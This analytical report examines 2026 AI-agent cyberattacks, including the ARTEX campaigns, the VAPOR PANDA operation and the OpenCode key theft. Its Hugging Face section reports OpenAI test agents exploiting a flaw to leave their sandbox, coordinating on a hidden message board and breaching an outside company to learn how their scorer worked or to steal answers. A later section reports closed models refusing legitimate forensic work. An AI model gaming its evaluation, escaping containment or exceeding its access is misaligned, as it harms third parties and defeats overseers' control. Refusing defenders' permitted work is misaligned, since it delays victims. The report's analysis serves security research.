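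The agent had handled a much harder problem well when it chose between products. One difference is that it could check its progress there by seeing whether a search found more installations. The operation also had to stay secret, but the operator may never have said so. Nothing in the agent's results would have revealed the problem, because a file server that shares too much appears to work just as well as one that shares the right folder. Agents may therefore keep making such mistakes even as they get better at carrying out attacks.

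Unit 42 argued that autonomy creates new risks for attackers because it leaves evidence that manual work would not. The session log is a clear example, since it recorded the agent's reason for each step, whereas a person would have kept most of that reasoning in their head. The exposure is less specific to agents, because hackers also leave their servers open without one. It is also easy to correct, so defenders cannot count on the next operator making the same mistake.

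### Three breaches in 460 attempts

Three organisations out of 460 targets is a success rate of about 0.7%, or 3% if the 11 notebook servers are included. The agent itself had no successes, so neither figure measures its performance.

Comparing these rates with those of other campaigns requires knowing what counted as a target in each. A scan may only check what software a machine runs, which takes seconds, while a full attack attempt can last for hours and involve many ways of getting in. Including more scans in the count makes the success rate look lower, even if the attacker is equally good at breaking in.

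The agent's search for workflow programs shows how large this effect can be. Suppose it had managed to breach one machine.

| What counts as a target | Number | Success rate with one breach |
|---|---|---|
| Every installation found in China | 25,209 | 0.004% |
| Addresses in the sample | About 100 | 1% |
| Machines checked for their version | About 40 | 2.5% |
| Machines with a vulnerable version | 3 | 33% |

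Unit 42 said the operator attempted to exploit 460 targets, but the figures it gave for individual attacks add up to only about 210, even with every address in the agent's sample included. It is not known how much effort went into the other 250 or so.

The 8% success rate in the 1,200-website campaign came from full attacks on shops that someone had already checked. If that check had rejected nine out of ten shops, the success rate for all the shops considered would have been 0.8%, about the same as the operator's 0.7%. The two rates are therefore poor evidence that one attacker was better than the other.

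### Whether later agents did better

The May session was a poor guide to what agents could do even at the time. The hacker in Addis Ababa was using Claude to break into companies through known flaws in the first half of the same year. The session shows one agent relying on published exploits and moving on when they did not fit, which IANS described as giving up "at first resistance". That is reasonable for an agent looking for any victim, but would be a serious weakness in one trying to breach a particular company.

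An agent can also help an attacker without breaking into systems itself. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began delegating mundane tasks to AI and using it to develop malicious software. The Zhuhai operator could have benefited similarly by having the agent find vulnerable machines and then attacking them by hand.

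Later agents got further on their own. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes a campaign from August and September in which Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn with DeepSeek and GLM models against at least 19 organisations. The agents gained access or took data at 10 of them, often when given little more than a web address and a one-line goal. Login requirements had stopped the agent in May, but these agents got past some by guessing passwords and exploiting a flaw in how a website created accounts. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) adds that the campaign exposed more than a million personal records at one organisation.

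Ten out of 19 is 53%, but neither this rate nor the 8% from the 1,200-website campaign is comparable with 0.7%. This is because the attackers had picked these organisations, ran some operations for more than 50 hours and gave the agents some help. One task came with network addresses and shared passwords collected beforehand. When a cheaper DeepSeek model failed against a target, the attackers appear to have tried again with a stronger one. The model, the harness and the time spent on each target may all have contributed to the improvement over May, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

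A second DeepSeek agent was more persistent. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the research group Malbear Labs found transcripts of an agent that had spent more than two weeks attacking a telecommunications provider and 13 organisations hosted on its systems. When security software blocked one of its attempts, the agent changed its approach without being told to, and it wrote a replacement for a tool that the software had blocked. The operator set some limits and otherwise checked in occasionally.

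The agent reported reaching millions of patient records, but Malbear did not say whether it had confirmed this with any victim. Malbear found the transcripts in an unprotected folder on the internet, so this attacker had not kept the operation secret either.

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, about a ransomware case the team responded to, provides the best evidence from a victim's side. A person set the goals and made the important decisions, while agents mapped a company's network, collected passwords and took control of its central store of secrets. The attack took less than 10 hours, while Unit 42 would expect human teams to take about two weeks. During the ransom negotiations, the attacker claimed to have used frontier models, the most capable available, so the choice of model may explain much of the gap between these agents and the one in May.

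These later agents still depended mostly on familiar weaknesses, such as old flaws and poorly protected passwords, and ordinary precautions still stopped some of their attempts. In the ransomware case, the agents took the keys to the company's cloud accounts, but they then failed to plant backdoors in the files that set up its cloud systems because the company had restricted changes to those files.

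## South Korean finance and a Chinese espionage campaign: the ARTEX tool

In October 2026, CrowdStrike published two reports on attackers who used ARTEX, a harness that coordinates a team of agents. One attacker was an unidentified and apparently inexperienced hacker who stole data from South Korean financial companies. The other was VAPOR PANDA, an espionage group active since 2021. Both ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek models, so comparing the two cases gives some idea of what agents add for people who already know how to hack.

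### What ARTEX is

ARTEX contains no AI model of its own. It connects to outside models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), which relays research by the security company Wiz, reports that the operator supplies a target and an objective. A planner agent then picks the next step, worker agents carry it out with common hacking tools, and every result goes into a shared graph. Cairn works similarly, and ARTEX's documentation cited it as a design reference, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

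The FBI warned on 13 November that ARTEX could automate an intrusion from the first survey of a target to the theft of data (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). People still have to choose the target and use the data the agents steal.

A developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July. The Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. In September the tool won a hacking contest run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. Attackers had been using it since at least August.

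The GitHub page told users not to test ARTEX on live systems, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), another Reuters story. Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's first report, and denied responsibility for any illegal use, but people who already had copies could keep them. IntelFusions reports more than 12,000 forks (copies made by other GitHub users), while the internet-scanning company Censys estimates that only 1,500 to 2,000 users had bookmarked ARTEX. These figures are hard to reconcile, since a project normally collects more bookmarks than forks. Even a few copies would have kept the tool in circulation, though, and there is also a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO.

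Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. There are probably fewer attackers than that, because security testers also use the tool and one person can run several panels. Somebody had hidden a backdoor in a packaged copy of ARTEX that people downloaded about 9,000 times, although YAC News mentions no known case of anyone using the backdoor.

### The attacker in South Korea

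CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October, describes attacks from late September to early October. Like most of the cases above, this one came to light through files that a hacker had left open. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), relaying a BleepingComputer article, reports that the files included Claude Code session histories and ARTEX settings. The targets in the files overlapped with the companies named in earlier news of the breaches, including Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank.

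The attacker got into a loan inquiry service for brokers at one bank and a mobile work system for employees at another, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). Both were peripheral systems, and the published accounts do not describe a breach of a core banking platform. That may explain why they report stolen personal and card data and some outages, but no missing deposits.

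The main model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The attacker also used Claude Code with two models from other companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, so the headlines about "Claude agents" are partly misleading. Bot Mutiny points out that the model behind the attacker's other Claude Code sessions is unknown.

CrowdStrike did not attribute the attacks to any named group, but it judged with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It cited the Chinese-made tool and the Chinese-language prompts. The prompts are much better evidence of language than the tool, which anyone could download and someone has translated into English.

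Neither reason bears on the attacker's motive. Better evidence is that the attacker asked Claude where hackers sell stolen Korean data. BleepingComputer nevertheless reported that the attacker had no specific plan to make money. The attacker could have wanted money without having such a plan, because someone with a plan would probably have known where to sell the data before stealing it.

The attacker also asked for help with a résumé, as the hacker in Addis Ababa had done. The résumé described a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, and CrowdStrike thought the details probably belonged to the attacker. A man who answered a call to the phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters that he knew nothing about the matter. The details could be false or borrowed, since a hacker may want a résumé under another name. Reuters wrote on 8 October that the suspect "may be" the person described in the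 résumé, and a day later that CrowdStrike had called that person "most likely" the suspect, although CrowdStrike's report had not changed in between.

### What officials and companies confirmed

South Korean officials and banks confirmed the breaches and the number of people affected. CrowdStrike provided the evidence that an AI agent carried them out.

| Finding | Who reported it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
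| About 25,000 customers affected | Shinhan Bank | The bank's own disclosure |
| 119 customers affected | KB Kookmin Bank | The bank's own disclosure |
| 16 financial companies hacked, roughly 100,000 people exposed | South Korean regulators | Confirmed incidents |
| ARTEX used in the attacks | CrowdStrike | Files on the attacker's servers |
| About 67,000 people's data taken in attacks with ARTEX | FBI | Research by CrowdStrike, Zscaler and CERT-EU |

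The regulators' figures come from *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026), a Korea Herald interview with CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers. The regulators' total is about 33,000 people higher than the FBI's. Other hackers may have attacked some of the 16 companies, or the FBI's sources may have finished counting earlier. Either way, it would be a mistake to attribute all 16 incidents to ARTEX.

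South Korean police opened an investigation, and President Lee Jae Myung called for a robust response. A spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry said on 8 October that the ministry was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking.

Most of the case details in the FBI's alert came from companies, so it offers limited independent confirmation. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the alert's statement that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, a figure YAC News attributes to Microsoft. A later FBI announcement, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), draws on the bureau's own investigations as well as reports from victims. It uses "Super Intelligence" where other sources write AI, and describes ARTEX as one example of a wider move to largely automated attacks. It does not give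 the number of attacks the FBI investigated itself.

The first alert came out in the same week as several large outages in the United States, including a nationwide halt to flights. Stanton (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of them to ARTEX.

### The attacks in Japan

Several Japanese companies disclosed data leaks at about the same time. On 19 October, the security company GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae announced it had found ARTEX on a system that attackers had used against about 20 Japanese companies. GMO had already suspected from victims' logs that the attackers were using AI. EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) adds that GMO found six more attack systems that used AI.

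According to *AI 攻擊工具 ARTEX 鎖定約 20 家日企 資安威脅升溫* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the announcement, nine of the 20 companies belonged to one industry, and each of the other six systems also concentrated on a particular industry. This suggests that somebody divided up the targets, which would fit GMO's view that a single group may have been behind several of the incidents. GMO passed its findings to the police.

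Eight of the companies that GMO identified as targets had disclosed leaks in September or October. It isn't clear how many of the eight were attacked from the system with ARTEX on it rather than from the other six systems. Finding ARTEX on a server also doesn't prove that the attackers used it for a particular break-in, since they could have used other software on the same machine.

News reports went further. Blick ran a story from the news agency AFP under the headline *Un IA chinoise a piraté des millions de données au Japon* (2026), or "A Chinese AI hacked millions of pieces of data in Japan", but its summary said only that millions of customers' records might be compromised. Greig described the Japanese victims as financial institutions, but the eight companies were in retail, logistics and finance, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

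The Japanese and South Korean attacks involved the same tool and occurred in the same period and region, but this is weak evidence of a common attacker because the tool was free to download. GMO and a large American security company compared the two sets of attacks and found similarities and differences in how the attackers set up their servers and avoided defences.

### VAPOR PANDA

CrowdStrike gives each group a two-word name. The second word marks the country CrowdStrike links the group to, and the first distinguishes it from other groups from that country. PANDA stands for China, and Cyber Daily uses CrowdStrike's name Golden Chollima for a group linked to North Korea. The name therefore records CrowdStrike's conclusion and isn't further evidence for it. CrowdStrike gave no such name to the attacker in the South Korean case, even though it thought this person probably spoke Chinese.

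The company's second report, of 29 October, attributes a much larger campaign to VAPOR PANDA. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) dates the start of the campaign to 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents and telecommunications companies, as well as American think tanks, defence firms and semiconductor firms. Over 11 days, CrowdStrike watched one ARTEX controller attack organisations in at least 14 countries.

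CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had broken into nine organisations and kept operating inside them. At least 12 more faced attempts to guess or find passwords. The confirmed victims included an interior ministry in the Middle East and the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, where the intrusions were extensive, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026).

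Nine out of 200 is 4.5%. Trent cites press comments that roughly 70% of the targets, or about 140 organisations, showed signs of intrusion. That figure included evidence in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence, and such evidence could be anything from a working login to an agent's own claim of success. Nine is the safer number, although the true total may well be higher.

A person directed the agents throughout. The transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered contain orders in Chinese, labelled "human instruction" and timestamped in China's time zone. The operator stepped in at decision points, for example to tell the agents to look for the passwords of powerful accounts. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied a file from 2022 that contained old access keys. The owner had apparently never changed them, and the agent used them to read mailboxes. This campaign was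 "supervised" on the four-level scale.

In one order, the operator asked for machines that did not run Falcon, CrowdStrike's security product. CrowdStrike had an obvious interest in publishing this, since it implies that attackers avoid machines that Falcon protects. But the order also shows that the operator knew what would get the agents caught.

CrowdStrike expressed less doubt about who was responsible than in the South Korean case. The attackers installed a backdoor derived from ShadowPad, a malware family, and CrowdStrike has followed the group for years. Language and time zone alone would not have been enough to identify the attackers, because both could fit many people outside the Chinese government. Bot Mutiny found no confirmation from any government or victim.

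CrowdStrike got the transcripts because VAPOR PANDA's controller occasionally exposed its files. Fagerland had assumed that state hackers would know how to secure a control panel.

### What agents add for skilled attackers

CrowdStrike concluded that ARTEX allowed "a small team to pursue a wider target set" and that the group's mission had not changed. In *ARTEX*, a German article on the report, Cornelißen (2026) similarly writes that the tool probably helped the group gain more access in less time. Trent found nothing new in the techniques either. He thought the agents found old mistakes faster and in more places.

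An experienced hacker spends much of an intrusion waiting for scans, reading their output and trying again. If agents do this work and each intrusion needs the operator's attention only 10% of the time, one person can run about ten intrusions at once, or about 20 if each needs only 5%. This works as long as the agents can carry on alone until the next difficult decision, even if they are no better than the operator.

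Trent cites press comments that the agents ran more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with about 40 for a person at a keyboard. One operator with ARTEX probably does the work of far fewer than the 38 people this ratio implies, because agents try many things that an expert would skip.

Other evidence also suggests that ARTEX is widely used. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used the tool "to accelerate their existing workflows". One is Salt Typhoon, and two have names ending in Sleet, Microsoft's label for North Korean groups. This further weakens CrowdStrike's use of ARTEX as a sign that the attacker in the South Korean case spoke Chinese. Another of the six, Storm-3358, is a criminal group that began attacking financial organisations with ARTEX in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial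 sector* (2026).

Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used the tool to go after many targets through one breach. It broke into a backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' accounts. The FBI counted these as attempts and did not say how many succeeded. Agents suit this kind of attack because one breach produces thousands of similar follow-up tasks, more than a small team could do by hand.

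Amazon studied several other groups with links to China and found one operation whose agents stole keys to other people's AI accounts, then used those accounts to search for more keys at the owners' expense. CrowdStrike's argument that the token budget is the main limit on a campaign would hardly apply to such a group.

The best evidence that agents give skilled attackers new abilities is a September attack on the network of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group that looks for security flaws and warns the owners. The institute said that ARTEX was behind the attack, which went from first access to full control in 12 minutes and used two flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Finding such flaws is difficult even for good hackers, so if the agent found both, it added more than speed. The institute believed that the agent had acted autonomously, but an attacker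 could have supplied the flaws beforehand, much as VAPOR PANDA's operator supplied the old keys.

Being able to attack more targets could also change which ones a group chooses. Since 2021 VAPOR PANDA had mainly spied on governments, think tanks, and energy and mining companies, but the October targets included pharmaceutical and semiconductor firms. With spare capacity, the group could try organisations that had never justified a week of an operator's time. New orders from whoever directs the group could also explain the wider range of targets, so it doesn't prove that the tool caused the change.

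Comparing the group's results before and after it adopted ARTEX would be more conclusive. CrowdStrike had not seen the group use AI tools before, so its earlier campaigns could serve as a baseline if CrowdStrike counted targets and breaches in the same way. Nine confirmed intrusions in 11 days is a rate of about 25 a month, which would be a big improvement if the group used to manage two a month but a small one if it already managed 20.

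The same tool seems to have had a different effect in South Korea, where the attacker was relatively unskilled. When Moon asked what AI had enabled the attacker to do, Meyers answered, "All of it," though he also blamed the breached systems' poor security. Paganini (2026), in *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI*, similarly attributes the scale of the attacks he describes to AI, and much of their success to old systems and weak security. VAPOR PANDA's operator could recognise a useful old file, steer the agents away from monitored machines and decide which ministry deserved more effort. Those skills are more useful when one person can apply them to many intrusions at once, so agents may add more to the number of serious breaches by experts than by beginners, even if beginners gain more new abilities.

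## Hugging Face and OpenCode: defending against automated attackers

Most of the attacks described so far were discovered because the attackers left their own files exposed. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected an intrusion itself and published an account within days. The attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing, and nobody had told them to break into anything outside the test. In October, an attacker's AI model spent about two days trying to get into the systems of OpenCode, which makes a coding agent.

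### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had given its agents hacking exercises to measure how well its models could turn known flaws into working exploits. It ran the exercises in a sandbox, which should have had no open connection to the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. OpenAI later reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, some of which were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Some found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied them with software, and used it to reach the internet.

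*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the automatic scorer worked, though OpenAI's report puts more weight on stealing the answers. METR's account of the motive is less certain than the existence of the message board, because METR's staff had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

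The agents got in on Saturday 11 July with a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers run their commands. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one machine to having administrator access to several groups of servers. They also collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models.

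| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI flags the agents' activity, and staff on call decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents move through Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
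| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the break-in affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flags new activity by agents inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI thus learned of its agents' role nine days after they had entered Hugging Face, and only because agents had also begun to attack OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios, people familiar with the investigation likewise told Reuters that OpenAI had noticed nothing until after the FBI knew of the break-in.

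Hugging Face was faster, though it also lost time. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a group of related alerts revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dates the discovery to earlier that week, so the agents probably had a day or two before anyone responded. The company has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

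The amount of evidence was another difficulty. The attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events, and an analyst who spent 30 seconds on each would need over 140 hours to read it. Hugging Face had AI agents reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen passwords and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. In a later account quoted by Willison (2026), the company's staff wrote that a person could have found and used the same weaknesses. The attacking agents were faster because they could test more routes and replace a failed one sooner.

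### Whether the agents' goal prevented worse damage

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, argued in September that Hugging Face "was spared because of the agent's intent, not the defense" (Alspach, 2026, *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*). According to Kurtz, the agents had stolen passwords and held administrator access, and Hugging Face's security tools had recorded their activity without raising enough alarms. But he said the agents were trying to pass a test rather than do damage.

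The access they gained supports Kurtz. They could start programs with wide powers on Hugging Face's servers, so a criminal with the same access could probably have deleted data or demanded a ransom. It is less clear how far the criminal would have got, because deleting or encrypting large amounts of data tends to attract attention quickly, and Hugging Face might have reacted sooner to that than to quiet copying.

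Hugging Face was lucky that the agents had a limited goal, and also that the attack wound down when it did. METR found that this happened after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine. A criminal's agents would have had no reason to stop then. Although the agents' goal limited the damage, it also led them to Hugging Face, where they expected to find material about the test.

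Kurtz concluded that the attackers had the most capable AI and the defenders did not. He launched SafeMind, a CrowdStrike system of AI models for defenders, the same day. CrowdStrike had advised OpenAI during its investigation, so he may have known details that were not public, but he was also talking about a client.

Other developers' agents have also entered outside systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Meta confirmed a case that CNN covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed the break-ins described in The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s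 AI* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies, though these may not all have involved another company's systems.

A company under attack can't easily tell whether an AI agent has escaped from a test or is being used to commit a crime. Hugging Face did not know which model it was facing or who was running it. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its passwords, as it would have after a theft.

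### How the attackers reached OpenCode's users

OpenCode's coding agent works with other companies' models. Its Console service lets a team share access to those models by storing the team's API keys, which are secret codes that let software use a model at the account owner's expense. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, explains that team members never see the keys. This reduces the risk of a leak within the team, but Console then holds many customers' keys in one place.

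On the night of 16 October, someone got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down and that still held some of these keys. OpenCode does not explain how in its announcement or its email to users, as Poireault quotes them. The money came from users' accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although Forlini wrote that the attackers broke into OpenCode user accounts. A stronger OpenCode password would probably not have protected anyone, because the attackers took the keys from the company's own system.

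Forlini's figure of 1.4% of users should also be 1.4% of Console users, according to OpenCode, and only those who had linked an outside provider were affected. The company's chief executive has claimed that OpenCode has about 13 million monthly users overall, and 1.4% of that would be 182,000 people. The number affected is probably far lower, but OpenCode has not said how many people use Console.

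Users posted their bills online. 新智元's *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026), a Chinese report, describes one person who lost $400 from an Anthropic account and another who lost more than $1,700. Some accounts topped up automatically when the balance ran out. FintecDaily's *大批API账户被刷爆，OpenCode遭黑客围攻48小时，官方甩锅* (2026) says the larger loss happened in a single day and mentions a victim whose Google Cloud account shut down when the unusual activity triggered fraud controls. A business could lose more money from such a shutdown than from the bill. These are individual cases, and nobody has published a total.

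OpenCode linked the breach to "a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger model. This takes a very large number of answers, so an attacker doing it can use stolen keys immediately instead of selling them. The attackers' heavy use of the most capable models fits this explanation, although someone reselling cheap access might have used the same models.

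The evidence that an AI model carried out the attack comes from Dax Raad, a co-founder of the company behind OpenCode. He wrote on 18 October that a model had been "non-stop trying to attack our systems for the past 48 hours". That period began around the night of the breach, so much of this activity must have come after the attackers had the keys. Raad's statement doesn't establish that the AI found the way into the old system, or that its later attempts achieved anything. An ordinary script can also attack for two days without a break. OpenCode's logs would be better evidence of an agent if they showed that the attacker changed its approach after each failure.

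OpenCode emailed the affected users on the morning after the breach and alerted the three AI companies. Lydia Hallie of Anthropic announced that the company had cancelled every Claude key it suspected had leaked. Cancelling a key stops a thief from using it, but the owner's software also stops working until it has a new one. The security company Safeguard therefore advised users to create replacement keys before cancelling the old ones, and to set spending limits on the new keys. However capable the attacker's AI was, a limit of $100 a day would have reduced the $1,700 loss to about $100.

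### When closed models refuse to help defenders

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its attack log with closed models, but the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company.

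Forlini wrote that GLM helped to "fend off the attack", which suggests the attack was still under way. Hugging Face described the model's job as forensic analysis, which means finding out what an intruder did. By OpenAI's dates, the agents' activity at Hugging Face ended on 13 July, so much of the analysis may have taken place after that. A refusal is more harmful while an attacker is still inside, because the delay gives the attacker more time.

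Forlini then writes that "the same thing happened" at OpenCode. This could mean that a closed model refused to help OpenCode too, or only that an AI model attacked it. Poireault's account mentions no refusal, and the most urgent task, cancelling the keys, needed no help from a model. Only the attack is known to have been similar, so OpenCode should not count as a second case of a model's refusal hindering a defender.

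The refusals at Hugging Face happened because an investigator and an attacker can send a model the same text. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 requests containing real attack code, 900 from defenders and 100 from attackers. If the requests look alike, a filter that blocks all the attackers' requests also blocks all 900 from defenders. Knowing who sent each request would help much more than a better text filter.

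OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that earlier in 2026 the company began to release its cyber capabilities only to "trusted defenders". That helps only defenders who arranged access before an attack. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused or say whether it had sought special access. It advised other companies to test a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready in advance, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

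Alex Levinson, who co-wrote a paper on how models refuse defensive work, goes further in an article on the website of Telkom University (2026). He calls the asymmetry between attackers and defenders "the paramount problem of our time" and argues that limiting what models can do will not make the world secure. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that security leaders from companies including Adobe and Zoom had made a similar argument in June. They wanted the Trump administration to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models because they thought the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Those models were closed, though, and a defender can want access to the strongest models without wanting anyone to publish their parameters.

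The refusals probably delayed Hugging Face only briefly, since it still finished the analysis in hours, but their full effect is unknown. As a company that hosts AI models, it also had the hardware to run a large one and staff who knew which to choose. A hospital or a small shop in the same situation might have had to work without a model.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Hugging Face's experience became an argument in a wider dispute about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more. The case for restricting them needs all of the following premises:

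1. Open-weight models are capable enough to carry out real attacks.
2. They are cheap enough for many attackers to use.
3. Their developers cannot reliably add safeguards, watch for abuse or withdraw a model after its release.
4. Attackers would do less harm if they had only closed models.
5. The harm avoided would be greater than what defenders would lose.

Jessica Ji's comments to Forlini support the claims about capability and cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stresses the lack of control. He wrote in a statement published by Anthropic that open-weight models "potentially" present a higher risk than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and a release cannot be undone.

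There is good evidence that open models can carry out cyberattacks, at least against poorly defended targets. Attackers running Cairn and ARTEX on DeepSeek models broke into real organisations. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated on 16 October that the best open models could do roughly what the best closed models could do in cybersecurity in March or April. By October, the best open models had probably caught up with the older closed models that the hacker in Addis Ababa used.

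The gap matters more for difficult attacks, such as those that use previously unknown flaws. Defenders with access to the best closed models have about half a year to find and repair flaws before an open model of similar ability reaches everyone. Brockman's title refers to this kind of head start, though he put the gap at "only a few months". For example, a company that needed three months to find its most serious flaws and two to repair them would finish within a six-month gap. If refusals or the wait for approval delayed its start by two months, it would finish a month too late. Attackers who manage to misuse a closed model don't have to wait for an open one.

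Cost is the least disputed part of the argument, given NorForge's estimate of about $5 for an average attempt.

Amodei is also right that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The practical difference between open and closed models is smaller than this suggests, because closed models' safeguards also fail, as they did with Aurora and the hacker in Addis Ababa. The Decoder's summary of Amodei's statement also notes that AI companies already see attempts to misuse closed models in their usage data. But a closed model's developer can at least find the people responsible later, close their accounts and warn the victims, as Anthropic did in 2025.

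It is much harder to establish whether attackers would do less harm without open models. Gambit's card thief used cheap Chinese models for some tasks and an older Claude model for others, after newer models had refused. Without open models, an attacker like this might open more accounts with closed ones or steal other people's keys. Having to do so would make attacks more expensive and riskier, which might discourage some people. Attackers would still have the open models they had already downloaded.

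Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about this risk, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he said he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models. Forlini reported that Amodei and others thought governments might need to restrict how such models are distributed and used. These two positions are compatible if he would limit only the release of models with dangerous capabilities. But a US law limiting their release would not bind the Chinese developers whose models appear in most of these attacks.

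People who favour open models say that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Their clearest example, Hugging Face, supports part of this claim. An open model did work that closed models had refused, and using it kept sensitive data inside the company. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the incident the strongest case so far that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

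The same incident provides no evidence about how much open models help attackers, because the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's closed models with some safeguards switched off. It also doesn't establish whether Hugging Face needed an open model or just a closed one that would answer its requests. If OpenAI or Anthropic could have verified Hugging Face's staff within minutes, GLM's only remaining advantage would have been privacy.

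Companies on both sides of the dispute have a commercial interest in it. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter in July urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Anthropic, the most prominent company not to sign, sells access to closed models, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open ones. OpenAI signed even though Brockman expected a forthcoming open model to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". So it is possible to accept that open models help attackers and still oppose restricting them, for example because defenders need them or a restriction wouldn't work.

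### What evidence would settle the matter

The use of an open model should count as a harm or a benefit only to the extent that it changed the outcome, but both sides tend to count every use. Open models help defenders more than attackers if the harm that defenders could not have prevented without them is greater than the harm from attacks that would not have happened without them. The 1,200-website campaign counts as a harm of open models only to the extent that the hacker could not have run it on a closed model for a similar price. Likewise, the benefit to Hugging Face is only the damage it avoided by using GLM instead of its next best option, which may have been several days of manual work.

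To estimate *A*, investigators could record which model each attacker used and what the attacker did after the model refused a request or the provider closed the account. If most attackers switched to an open model and were just as successful, open models would be undermining the safeguards on closed ones. The availability of open models would matter less if most attackers opened another account, or gave up only when they ran out of money. The logs that OALABS and Gambit recovered contain this kind of information, but only about careless attackers.

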